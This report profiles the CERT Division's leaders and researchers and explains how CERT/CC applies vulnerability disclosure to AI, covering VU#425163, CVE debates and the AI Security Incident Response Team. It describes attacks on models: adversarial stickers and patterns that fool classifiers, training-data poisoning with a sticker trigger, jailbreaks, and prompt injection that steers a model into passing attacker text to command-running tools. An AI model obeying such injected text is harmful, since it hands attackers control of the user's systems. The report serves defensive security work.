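# The CERT Division's leaders and researchers and their work on AI security

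## Who leads the CERT Division and who works on AI security there

The CERT Division is the cybersecurity division of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre in Pittsburgh that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of the world's first computer security incident response team, which the SEI founded in 1988. For most of its history, its staff looked for weaknesses in ordinary software, warned the companies responsible and told the public once a fix was ready. In recent years some of them have taken the same approach to artificial intelligence. They argue that many flaws in AI systems are vulnerabilities in the usual sense, that AI needs its own incident response team, and that people who find such flaws should report them much as security researchers report bugs, though other researchers dispute some of these views.

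Four people at the CERT Division have done the most to argue that AI needs what the division already does for software. Gregory Touhill has directed the division since 2021. Lauren McIlvenny runs its AI incident response team, and Allen Householder and Vijay Sarvepalli work on how vulnerabilities get reported and fixed. Because all four argue from inside the division, it helps to know how it works and who pays for it.

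### The institute and its divisions

The Defense Department created the SEI in 1984 to bring engineering discipline to the software it was buying, and the institute opened early the next year. Its legal form is that of a federally funded research and development center, a body that works for the government under long contracts while a university or company operates it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*, the department extended the university's contract in 2025 for another five years. (Newer Carnegie Mellon announcements call the sponsor the Department of War.)

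About 553 people work at the SEI in three technical divisions, according to Carnegie Mellon University's advertisement for a new head of the institute. The Software Solutions Division works on how agencies acquire, build and maintain complicated software. The other two both do work involving AI, and outsiders easily confuse them.

The AI Division dates from July 2021. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021) gives its purpose as "AI engineering", which means turning one-off models into systems that an agency can build repeatedly and rely on. Matthew Gaston, who had run the SEI's Emerging Technology Center, became the division's first director. The AI Division is mainly concerned with making AI systems work, while the CERT Division studies how attackers could break them and how to respond when that happens. Their work overlaps, since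 security is among the AI Division's stated aims and the CERT Division has had a group working on best practices for securing machine learning systems. The Software Engineering Institute's *The CERT Division* lists that work alongside older specialities such as malware analysis and insider threats.

The CERT Division includes its original team, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which receives vulnerability reports and coordinates the response to them. The SEI founded it in 1988 after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled a large part of the early internet. In a speech at Carnegie Mellon, the director of CISA, the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, called the team the model for CERTs around the globe and a key partner in creating US-CERT, the government's own version, in 2003. The SEI set up the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in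 2023.

"CERT" once stood for Computer Emergency Response Team but is now a trademark and officially no longer an acronym. Touhill told Federal News Network in 2021 that dropping the words had been a strategic move, because the division did not want to be stuck reacting to problems it might have prevented. In 2023 the SEI went back to using "incident response" in a name, for its work on AI.

### Who pays

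The Defense Department is the SEI's main customer. Carnegie Mellon University's *Paul Nielsen to Conclude Over Two Decades of Guiding the SEI's Growth* puts the institute's funding at nearly $3 billion over Nielsen's more than two decades as director. That averages less than $150 million a year, but annual funding more than tripled during his tenure, so recent years must be well above the average. Some of the growth came from other federal agencies and from industry. The SEI is allowed to work for both, according to a staff biography in Infosecurity Magazine. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, paid for the documentation of the platform CERT/CC uses to handle its cases, under the university's contract to operate the SEI (CERT/CC, 2025).

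This arrangement gives CERT/CC some independence from the vendors whose products it examines, which is useful when the vendor is a large AI company. CERT/CC is much less independent of the US government, which funds it, buys AI systems and runs offensive cyber operations. Researchers send CERT/CC reports of weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. Nothing here suggests that it has misused such a report, but anyone proposing it to researchers and companies as the place to report AI flaws, especially to those outside the United States, has to address its ties to the government.

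### How CERT/CC handles a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to break a system's security, for instance to read data they aren't allowed to see or run their own code on another person's machine.

Most of the security field handles newly found weaknesses through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher reports the weakness privately, the vendor gets time to fix it, and then they publish. This is a compromise between publishing at once, which warns users but also helps attackers before any fix exists, and telling only the vendor, who may then keep the weakness quiet for years. The researcher and vendor often manage the process alone. CERT/CC is most useful when the vendor does not answer, or when the same weakness appears in many vendors' products and they all need to act together.

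For such cases CERT/CC runs VINCE, an online platform where the reporter, the vendors and the coordinators work together. The vulnerability usually receives a CVE ID, a public identifier issued under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, so that everyone who later writes about it or patches it can be sure they mean the same one. When the case is ready to be made public, CERT/CC may publish a vulnerability note, an advisory that describes the vulnerability, the affected vendors and the remedies.

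This process was already handling AI software by April 2024. The SEI's list of recent notes that month had three entries. One covered Spectre v2, a processor weakness, on Intel machines running Linux, and another covered a mistake in how several programming languages pass arguments to Windows. The third covered Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. Its Lambda layer allowed a person to put arbitrary code inside a model file, and the code could then run on the computer of whoever loaded the model. The Keras case fit the old definitions because the weakness lay in conventional code around the model, and developers could change that code. A model that misbehaves because of what it learned in training fits those definitions less well.

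### The directors, 1988 to 2021

Richard Pethia founded the original team and led it from 1988 to 2016. According to the SEI, it grew under him from a small incident response group into a research organisation of more than 200 people.

In February 2017, Carnegie Mellon University's *Personal Mention* (2017) announced Edward (Ned) Deets as the new director. Deets had retired from the Navy as a rear admiral after 32 years, joined the SEI in 2012 as a deputy director of CERT, and then founded the Software Solutions Division. By 18 March, the Pittsburgh *Post-Gazette* had reported that he had left, in a story whose headline appears in Cyware's *Director of CMU's CERT Cybersecurity Team Leaves* (2017).

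Roberta (Bobbie) Stempfley took over that June. She had previously established the Defense Department's computer emergency response team, served as acting assistant secretary for cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security, and then worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government (Lynch, 2017, *Stempfley Named Director of Software Engineering Institute's CERT Division*). She left in 2020 for the computer company Dell, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Roberta Stempfley*. Touhill was appointed on 19 April 2021.

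Every director since Pethia has come from a senior post in the armed forces or the federal government, both of which are customers of the division. Stempfley and Touhill had both been deputy assistant secretaries in the same Homeland Security office. Directors with this background would probably see AI security as a matter of national defence and organised response, and Touhill talks about security generally in those terms.

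### Touhill's career and his first priorities

Touhill spent 30 years in the US Air Force and retired as a brigadier general. According to Potomac Officers Club's *Gregory Touhill*, he received the Bronze Star and became chief information officer of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment for all the services. At Homeland Security he was deputy assistant secretary in the Office of Cybersecurity and Communications, and he also directed the department's national centre for monitoring and responding to cyber threats.

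In 2016 President Barack Obama made Touhill the first chief information security officer of the US government, responsible for the security of federal civilian networks. (The year is from Collins (2024), *Carnegie Mellon Appoints Gregory Touhill Director of Software Engineering Institute's CERT Division*.) He then went into industry, and his last job before CERT was president of Appgate Federal, which sells cybersecurity services to defence and civilian agencies. When the Software Engineering Institute (2021) announced his appointment, it noted that he was already teaching part-time at Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College. His background is in administration and command, and his degrees are in political science, systems management and strategic studies. The researchers who work for him have made most of the technical arguments about AI vulnerabilities.

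Soon after he arrived, he told SC Media that three aims topped his agenda, all of them for the whole SEI. The first was to modernise how the government develops and buys software. The second was to work towards "autonomous cyber operations and resilience", by which he meant systems that can keep working after an attack. The third was to secure a "computational and algorithmic advantage", which he explained as having better code than anybody else. He discussed AI under the second aim, as one of several emerging technologies, including quantum computing, that his teams should help customers adopt securely. He also mentioned the danger of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a system learns from. He did not propose a separate AI team in the interview.

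Touhill spent much more of the conversation on the problems of the day. He wanted organisations to give up perimeter defence, which puts a firewall around a network and trusts whatever is inside it, and adopt "zero trust", which checks every user and device each time they request access. The SolarWinds breach, in which attackers had slipped malicious code into a widely used product's updates, was recent, and he wanted buyers to know what components their software contained. He told Federal News Network that the federal government had enough good policies and that the problem was carrying them out.

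### A new director above him

Touhill has been director of the CERT Division for more than five years. A Cyber Security Summit speaker biography that was online in August 2026 still gives him that title, and no successor has been announced.

The 2026 leadership change was at the SEI, one level above the CERT Division. In February Carnegie Mellon announced that Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general, would step down as the SEI's director and chief executive once the university had found a successor. On 2 November it named Jason M. Brown to the post (Software Engineering Institute, *Carnegie Mellon University Names Jason Brown Next Director and CEO*, 2026).

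It is too early to say what Brown will do with the CERT Division. In its advertisement for the job, the university sought a chief executive who would be the institute's "principal ambassador" to senior defence officials, raise its profile in the Pentagon and "drive change where needed". The university also wanted to preserve the SEI's independence and neutrality. These aims can conflict in CERT/CC's work, because coordinating disclosure serves software users everywhere, not just the Pentagon.

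### The people who work on AI security

McIlvenny is technical director of the CERT Division's Threat Analysis Directorate and director of AISIRT, according to *Lauren McIllvany*, a National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) profile that misspells her surname. Her staff work on AI security, malicious code, vulnerability analysis and threat intelligence. Before joining the SEI, she was a senior data scientist at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, where she built tools that searched large bodies of text for early signs of attacks on national security. She is the only one of the four whose earlier career was close to machine learning.

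Householder is a vulnerability researcher at CERT/CC. He studies who should disclose a weakness to whom and in what order, and how an organisation should decide what to fix first. His papers contain much of the argument that these questions also arise for AI models.

Sarvepalli, also at CERT/CC, works more on individual cases. He analyses vulnerabilities, deals with vendors and the people who report them, and writes vulnerability notes. The Software Engineering Institute also lists him as an author of a post on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, its method for ranking vulnerabilities. The method replaces a single severity score with a short series of questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, and the answers are used to decide how fast to act.

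### Colleagues who study AI as a security tool

Other CERT researchers have studied how far AI can help defenders. Mark Sherman, listed in Secure Software by Design's *Closing Remarks* (2026) as Technical Director, Cyber Security Foundations, tested whether language models could spot insecure code. Between March 2023 and August 2024, his team took 1,223 examples from the SEI's secure coding standards for C, C++ and Java, some compliant and some not, and put them to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 4o and GitHub Copilot. They made 2,684 runs, too few for every tool to have seen every example. SC Media's *RSAC 2025* (2025) reported the results, but wrongly called Sherman the director of CERT. On insecure code, ChatGPT 3.5 was right less than 40% of the time in Java, less than 50% in C and just under 65% in C++. The newer tools still missed more than 30% of errors in Java and C++ and more than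 20% in C. They did best on the most common mistakes, catching 96% of expression errors in C and 92% of memory errors. Sherman concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and not analysing the programs. The figures fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if common mistakes were simply easier to spot. The models he tested are now several generations old, so his error rates are weak evidence of what a current model would miss.

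Jeff Gennari, Shing-hon Lau and Sam Perl of the CERT Division wrote a 2024 paper on evaluating large language models with two OpenAI staff, after OpenAI asked the SEI for help evaluating its models. They started from a problem described in Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models*. GPT-3.5 Turbo had done very well on a common exam for penetration testers, people who break into systems with the owner's permission, but nobody could tell what that meant for real work. The paper's 14 recommendations fall under four headings: defining the real-world task, representing it properly in the test, making the test robust, and presenting the results carefully. Part of the paper is now out of date. When it was written, there were no tools for letting a model act on a live system during a test at the scale required. Those tools now exist, and models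 routinely run commands and pursue open-ended goals on real machines. The team also expected language models to support human operators rather than work on their own, which has turned out to be too cautious. Their central advice has held up better. Lau wanted evaluators to test "the larger system that contains the model" rather than the model alone. With agents that is hard to avoid, because what an agent can do depends heavily on the tools and permissions people give it.

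## Whether a flaw in an AI model is a vulnerability

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The cause can be a coding mistake, a design decision or a change in the system's surroundings. A model that an attacker can fool seems to qualify, but it is less clear that the process security teams built for software bugs would help with such a model.

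*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020) examines what would change if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs. Jonathan Spring, then at CERT/CC, wrote it with Householder and two other SEI researchers, April Galyardt and Nathan VanHoudnos. They chose the CVE ID because security teams organise so much of their work around it. When US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only vulnerabilities with a CVE ID. Commercial scanning tools also rely on the IDs.

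### Algorithms and trained models

Spring and colleagues ran the thought experiment twice, once for algorithms and once for trained models. An algorithm here is the mathematical procedure that turns data into a model. The trained model, or "model object", is the resulting file, which has a version and which people may use for years. A flaw in an algorithm affects every model trained with it, while a flaw in a model object affects that model and perhaps closely related ones.

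Both ideas had some precedent. The cryptographic algorithm MD5 has a CVE ID because attackers can make two different inputs produce the same output. Apple's Face ID has one for a weakness that Apple fixed by improving its machine learning models, without giving details. The experiment left out ordinary programming errors in machine learning libraries, since CVE IDs already covered them. It also left out fairness and bias, which people do not usually treat as security questions.

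A model can also become vulnerable without changing. Householder argued in an earlier talk that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities until somebody invented aeroplanes. Similarly, stickers on stop signs became a security problem for machine learning only when self-driving cars arrived.

### Where the process breaks down

The thought experiment covers how a flaw would pass through six stages of vulnerability management. Discovery would change least, although many more people would be doing it, because academics had published more than 1,900 papers on fooling models since 2014. Counting the flaws would be difficult because, under the CVE rules, two flaws get separate IDs if a developer can fix one without fixing the other, and nobody knew how to fix these flaws. Every trained model was also vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every machine learning system would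 be released with open CVE IDs.

When analysts receive a report, they have to decide how urgent it is. They often start from CVSS, a standard severity score that runs from 0 to 10 and assumes a "reasonable worst case". An algorithm can end up in almost any product, so its worst case is very bad. Spring and colleagues scored the misclassification flaw in CERT/CC's vulnerability note VU#425163 at 10.0, partly because the same flaw might make a car crash. They attributed this score more to CVSS than to the flaw itself. Trained models would pose a similar problem, since most would score above 9.0, and there would be far more of them to score.

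The analysis stage is supposed to find the cause and a countermeasure. Organisations rarely know which algorithms their products contain, and vendors may refuse to tell them because it is a trade secret. A model object is easier to work with at this stage. The test case was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, two programs that detect people in images. Users of such a detector could switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed one, or require everyone on the site to wear a uniform.

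Coordination would come too late, since these flaws were already public, and no list showed which products used which algorithms or models. The researchers who had found the flaws would wonder why anyone was assigning an identifier years later. Some might stop sharing their models if they saw a CVE ID as a black mark.

Machine learning researchers are under pressure to publish quickly, and they usually do so without the private warning that coordinated disclosure gives vendors. Spring and colleagues were almost certain that this would cause conflict but would not predict how it would end. They noted one counterexample, OpenAI's release of its GPT-2 language model in stages over six months.

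In the response stage, an organisation finds and fixes its affected systems. A scanner can read a web server's version number, but it usually can't detect which algorithm produced the model inside a proprietary product. The IDs might therefore never be matched to a real system. Even if they were, the system's owner might have no fix to install, and would have to choose between adding protection around the model, accepting the risk and withdrawing the system.

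The four researchers made no firm recommendation. They were not worried about the extra volume because they expected at most several hundred new IDs a year, compared with about 20,000 that the CVE programme issued in 2019. They thought the main benefit would be getting machine learning researchers and security staff to talk to each other, which is a modest benefit given that many organisations have to act on the IDs.

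### A vulnerability with no vendor

CERT/CC had already published VU#425163 in March 2020. Householder, Spring and VanHoudnos wrote it with Oren Wright, so three of the paper's four authors were examining their own work. VU#425163 concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, that are trained by gradient descent. In gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, the computer repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors.

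The note defines the vulnerability formally. Let *x* be an input, *y* its label, *f* the network and *θ* its internal numbers. The goal of training is to find the *θ* that minimises the expected error, E[*L*(*f*(*θ*, *x*), *y*)], where *L* measures how wrong an answer is. Finding the true minimum is usually too hard, so training stops at a good enough value, *θ̂*. The vulnerability is that an attacker can find a second input *x′*, within a small distance *ε* of *x*, to which the network *f*(*θ̂*, ·) gives a completely different label. CERT/CC gave the example of a Tesla that researchers had steered into another lane on a closed course by putting stickers on the road. Such attacks took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time.

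The definition does not specify the size of *ε*. A network might resist changes of one size but fail on slightly larger ones, so a developer has no test that would show the vulnerability is gone.

It is hard to say who the vendor of gradient descent is. CERT/CC's note described a general problem, so CERT/CC notified nobody and listed no affected companies. A standards document specifies MD5, and the body behind that document can act as the vendor. Gradient descent, which people have used to train neural networks since the 1980s, has no such body. The academics who first described the method are the closest thing to a vendor, but Spring and colleagues thought that holding them responsible for maintaining it was a poor fit.

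There was also no patch. CERT/CC knew of no practical solution and recommended two partial ones. Developers could include manipulated examples in the training data, which makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee protection, and they could surround the model with ordinary security controls. Switching to a different training method might not help. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that attacks on neural networks are partly elaborations of attacks on older kinds of machine learning.

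Under the CVE rules of 2020, one identifier could cover a whole class of models. The rules called for a single ID when products share a specification that nobody can use securely, and separate IDs when a secure way exists but some products fail to follow it. Floating-point arithmetic, for instance, has known rounding errors, but programmers know how to handle them, so each program that mishandles them gets its own ID. No one knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, however, so Spring and colleagues concluded that, going by the rules alone, VU#425163 deserved a CVE ID.

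Several of them, and several CERT/CC analysts, were still inclined to put it in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of weakness. They were uneasy that the algorithm had no owner. They also pointed out that attackers cannot reach every model, and that organisations required by their own policy to promptly fix everything with a CVE ID would be unable to comply. The CWE option looks better, because a CVE ID is useful when it identifies the product a security team needs to replace or protect, and an ID for gradient descent would apply to nearly every neural network. CWE already had an entry, CWE-1039, for systems that handle manipulated inputs badly.

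NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further and rejects CVE IDs for nearly all models, including individual trained ones. NVIDIA, which has its own products to defend, sees susceptibility to manipulated inputs as a property of machine learning in general and places the fault in the application that exposes the model. It compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. There the flaw is in the application that passed the query on, and the database is working as designed. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because programmers know how to pass untrusted text to a database safely, while a self-driving car has to process whatever is on the road. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training. In that case a specific file is compromised, and users can replace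 it.

### The argument that AI is software

Spring later moved from the CERT Division to CISA. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, which Lai and Spring wrote there, makes a simpler case than the 2020 paper. Its first premise is that AI is a type of software. This is hard to dispute in one sense, since a model runs on ordinary computers and depends on ordinary code, even though no programmer wrote its behaviour line by line.

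The second premise is that AI failures can break security, and some clearly do. Manipulated inputs can hide an object from security camera software, and other attacks can extract private training data. But a failure such as a chatbot getting a date wrong usually doesn't violate anyone's security policy.

Lai and Spring conclude from these premises that existing security practice applies, and that AI engineers must adopt identifiers such as CVE IDs. McIlvenny and Touhill likewise hold that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. But the conclusion needs a third premise, that the existing process can cope with the way models fail, and Spring's own 2020 paper is good evidence that it often can't. Lai and Spring concede part of this when they call attacks that force misclassification "practically different" from the failure to check a program's input, though similar in concept. They reply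 that an attacker who can break into the server through an unpatched bug doesn't need to fool the model. That is a good reason to start with existing practice, but it doesn't show that existing practice is enough.

Musser and colleagues were more cautious after a 2022 workshop organised by Georgetown and Stanford universities. They adopted CERT/CC's definition and counted any vulnerability in an AI system as an AI vulnerability, whether it lies in the mathematics of the model or in how the model interacts with other components. But they found "deep uncertainty" about what counts. For example, sunglasses can defeat facial recognition, but most people who wear them are not attacking anything. They also warned that constantly retraining a model may remove one vulnerability and introduce another, so attacks and defences may not carry over between versions. They recommended experimenting with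 extensions to existing processes.

*Securing AI*, a separate brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the practical differences. Patches tend to be partial, expensive or bad for performance, and some vendors will not or cannot make them. Two users of the same base model may have different vulnerabilities because each has adapted it. Users therefore have more of the responsibility, and CSET wanted disclosures to inform them as well as vendors. The brief also described demonstration attacks as brittle and of little practical use, which is less accurate now that an attacker can sometimes get a model to run commands by feeding it text.

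### The case for a wider category

Sven Cattell of AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, and two researchers at the AI company Hugging Face wanted a separate process for disclosing flaws. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that designers set for the model. A model can have a flaw even if nobody has broken its security. For example, an image generator has a flaw if its maker promises freedom from demographic bias and it turns out to be biased.

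They gave several reasons why the disclosure process used for software would not be adequate for AI models. People expect models to make mistakes, so a vendor learns very little from one email that gets past a spam filter, but a repeatable method for getting past it matters a great deal. Claims of bias need sound statistics, and the person reporting may have picked unrepresentative examples. Many models also run on the vendor's own servers, where the vendor can change them without notice, and the reporter may then be unable to reproduce the problem.

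Under their proposal, the vendor publishes an extended model card, a document describing what the system is for and which known problems the vendor will not fix. A reporter then submits sample inputs and outputs that contradict the card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the reporter's claim and whether the claim is in scope. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data the reporter cannot see. Once the vendor or panel accepts a flaw, software retests later versions of the model for it. Cattell and colleagues planned to try the process at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference.

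The panel is the most useful part of the proposal, because without it a vendor can declare that its model is working as intended. The model card is a weaker basis because vendors write their own cards, and a vendor that promises little will have few reportable flaws. Cattell and colleagues tried to limit this with a "common use" clause, which would bring a use into scope once enough people had adopted it, but they did not set the threshold.

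The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Cattell and colleagues used the CVE programme's narrower definition of a vulnerability, which requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and Spring and colleagues had themselves set bias aside. A bug in the code that loads a model is a vulnerability by anyone's definition. Bias that breaks no security policy is a flaw that CERT/CC's process was not designed to handle. When an attacker manipulates a model to access data or take control of a system, that is a vulnerability by CERT/CC's definition, and the existing process has a good chance of working if there is an identifiable product and someone responsible for it.

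Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, are harder to classify. Most vendors keep them out of their security process. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) reports that policies accepted jailbreaks 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its CVE policy and sends reports of them elsewhere.

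### What the published advisories contain

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) provide a test of both positions in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. They searched the security advisories GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms related to language models, and found 295, affecting 133 software packages. After reading the documentation, they judged that 84 of the packages existed to run or manage language models, 16 often supported such systems, and 33 had little to do with them. They drew a random sample of 100 advisories for packages in the first two groups. Two researchers independently labelled each advisory using a list of ten language-model risks from OWASP, a software security organisation, and agreed closely.

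They found no new class of coding weakness. The most common types across the 295 advisories were old ones, such as letting an attacker inject code or commands and loading untrusted data unsafely. About four in five advisories already had a fix. This strongly supports Lai and Spring's position on the software around models, where the usual identifiers and patches evidently work.

The same 100 advisories looked different when classified by OWASP label. The supply chain of models, tools and other components was involved in 44, a model with too much freedom to act in 20, and prompt injection in 18, with some advisories having more than one label. In one case, an attacker's text could influence what a model passed to a tool, and the system sent that output unchecked to a component that ran commands. The advisory format records the coding error but has no place for the model's role in reaching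 it. A security team could install the patch without learning that attackers could get in through the model, leaving them the same route to the next bug.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a team of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 1.05% were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and 0.52% involved attacks on AI itself. Those attacks account for more than 600 entries, so the CVE programme does accept such cases, though the count depends on how well the agents sorted them. A working group drafting AI guidance for the CVE Board (2025) reported that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models.

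Neither study can show how common flaws are in the models themselves. GitHub's advisories cover packages that developers download, so a chatbot on a company's own servers would rarely appear in them, and OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE IDs for problems on its servers. None of the 100 labelled advisories concerned misinformation, and Shifat and colleagues thought this might be because of what people choose to report. A biased or unreliable model could do a lot of harm without appearing in either database.

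## The AI Security Incident Response Team and the case McIlvenny and Touhill make for it

The SEI set up AISIRT to help both when an AI system is misbehaving and its owner does not know why, and later, when somebody has understood the weakness and a security advisory can describe it.

### How the team began

The team was partly operational in August 2023 and fully operational that October, according to *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, Infosecurity Magazine's account of McIlvenny and Touhill's talk at the RSA security conference in May 2024. The Software Engineering Institute announced the team on 28 November 2023. McIlvenny and Touhill said they launched it because their data showed a continuous increase in both attacks on AI systems and attacks that used AI.

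Touhill described some of the evidence in a 2023 radio interview, Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*. People had told CERT/CC about attacks on data supply chains, algorithms, hardware, and software. They had also noticed outsiders scanning AI systems to work out which models and frameworks were in use. Touhill didn't say how many reports there were, and all of them were under embargo at the time. That is normal for coordinated disclosure, but it meant nobody outside could check how fast the attacks were increasing or how serious they were.

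Paul Nielsen, then the SEI's director, gave a more general reason in Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. He warned that adversaries might exploit AI vulnerabilities against national assets, and said that AI needed a coordination centre. The university added that the team would support the response capabilities called for in President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued a month earlier. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the team continued, and Carnegie Mellon listed it among the SEI's achievements that June.

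It is less clear whom the team serves. At the RSA Conference, McIlvenny and Touhill said it dealt with the AI systems that defence and national security organisations use or care about. The university announced that the team would cover "all sorts of AI systems", including commerce and lifestyle platforms, although it called critical infrastructure and defence the most important. Touhill told Federal News Network that his staff took reports from government, industry and consumers, because national security and national prosperity had become hard to separate. Anyone can report an AI problem through the web form that CERT/CC uses for software. But given who pays for the SEI, defence cases would probably come first if the team had more work than it could do.

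### Its parts and its people

McIlvenny and Touhill modelled AISIRT on an ordinary computer security incident response team and gave it four parts. The incident response element deals with trouble already under way. The discovery tools are meant to find weaknesses before an attacker does. The vulnerability management framework covers what happens after someone finds a weakness, including who needs to know and what they can do about it. A "situational awareness service" is meant to keep track of current threats to AI systems.

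The team lead must be able to explain technical findings to the people affected. The other members are system and database administrators, network engineers, threat intelligence researchers and machine learning practitioners. Specialists from the university or outside partners join when a case needs them. Most of these roles would exist on any incident response team, which fits the founders' view that AI security is largely ordinary security. It also makes sense if many of the faults are in the servers and databases around the model.

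McIlvenny sorted the team's work into three kinds of problem:

- Traditional software vulnerabilities. For example, the small programs that run AI calculations on graphics processors can leak sensitive information from memory.
- Weaknesses that belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that make a trained model misbehave, leak data or learn the wrong thing.
- Flaws that allow a joint attack. An intruder might use an ordinary bug to get into a server and then corrupt the data that a model will learn from.

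### Working out what went wrong

In *Creating an AI Security and Incident Response Team*, a webinar for the group Women in CyberSecurity, McIlvenny discussed what to do when an AI system is "acting funky". The owner needs to know whether the cause is a design defect, poisoned data or an adversary's attack.

Suppose a military base uses a model to recognise vehicles on its gate cameras, and one day the model misses a truck. The guard sees the same failure whatever the cause. The model may have a design defect because its training pictures included few trucks of that type. Someone may have poisoned the data by adding pictures that taught the model to ignore any truck with a certain sticker. Or the training data may have been clean, and an attacker found a pattern that the finished model misreads and stuck it on the truck.

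Investigators could start by running the footage through a saved copy of the model. If the copy recognises the truck, the fault is probably elsewhere. The camera may be faulty, or an intruder may have replaced the model file. If the copy misses the truck too, they could try other pictures of similar trucks. Failure on most of them suggests a defect. If the model fails only when the sticker is there, they would suspect a deliberate attack and search the training data for pictures containing the sticker. Finding some would point to poisoning. If they found none, an attack on the finished model would be more likely, though they might have missed the pictures.

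The remedy depends on the cause. More training data may fix a defect. If someone poisoned the data, the base would have to stop using the model and find out who was able to alter the data. If someone fooled a sound model from outside, there may be no complete fix, and the base would need another check at the gate.

In his interview, Touhill explained why such an investigation is hard in practice. AI systems often spread their work across several clouds run by different vendors, so different organizations may hold the footage, the model and the logs. The systems also involve far more data than ordinary commercial ones, so searching the training set is slow. There are many kinds of model, and one system may contain code in several programming languages. Finally, he said that a generative model keeps learning while its data changes, so investigators can "never really quite replicate" the moment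 when something went wrong.

He overstated that last point. Developers normally train a generative model and then release a fixed version, which does not learn from each conversation. An organisation that has kept the model version, inputs and settings can often reproduce a failure closely. Reproducing it is much harder when a vendor has replaced the model without notice, or when an AI agent acted on a web page that has since changed. Much of the difficulty is therefore in record-keeping, which organisations can improve before an incident.

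Touhill also called some of the problems reported to CERT/CC "self-inflicted wounds", because developers had skipped established software engineering practices in a race to get to market. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, made a similar complaint. He argued that organisations deploy AI faster than they update their preparations for incidents, according to the programme of a workshop held by NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute.

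### The lessons of 2024

McIlvenny and Touhill presented eight lessons at the RSA Conference after running the team for a little over six months. Three would apply to almost any new software: weaknesses can occur anywhere in the system, developers need training in secure methods, and red teams should attack the system throughout its development. Another three were about how AI fits existing practice: security processes were mature but should keep evolving, AI systems differed from ordinary IT in several ways, and their complexity made problems harder to diagnose. The other two were that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and that the tools to find them were lacking.

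They also had a long list of questions they could not answer, including what standard of care developers and users of AI would have to meet and what a company should do if it finds its intellectual property in someone else's AI system. Touhill said that questions about AI security "still greatly outnumber answers" and asked the audience to share their experience.

### Are AI vulnerabilities cyber vulnerabilities?

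Touhill had argued for this in the 2023 interview, mostly from experience. He said that the reports reaching CERT/CC mirrored what security staff had seen over more than 30 years, and that models and frameworks are software. He thought AI and conventional systems had much more in common than not, and usually differed in scale. But people go to CERT/CC to report software vulnerabilities, so the AI reports it receives are likely to resemble them, which weakens his argument. The lesson is also partly true by definition, because McIlvenny counts adversarial machine learning weaknesses as vulnerabilities.

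The best evidence against the lesson comes from the research organisation RAND. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) examined generative AI systems part by part, from the training data to the network's layers and the user interfaces. They identified 31 classes of vulnerability and concluded that most were fundamentally different from traditional software flaws. Many arise from the make-up of the data or the statistical way a model learns.

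That count is of kinds and doesn't measure how often each kind occurs. In the CVE entries that Maugeri sorted, conventional vulnerabilities outnumbered attacks on AI itself, although disclosures of such attacks had picked up since 2024. Both results can be right. The lesson fairly describes the AI cases that security teams record, but it is a poor guide to how a model can fail.

*Position* (2024), a paper on vulnerability disclosure and AI security, went much further and said that applying existing cybersecurity methods to AI is "doomed to fail". Its reasons include the need to protect intellectual property in data and models, the difficulty of getting anyone to take ownership of a vulnerability, and uncertainty about what others need to know to learn from an incident. These problems are real, but "doomed" seems too strong. The first two are familiar from ordinary software, where vendors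 guard their source code and argue about who is responsible. The paper also proposes an independent third party, which is roughly what CERT/CC already is.

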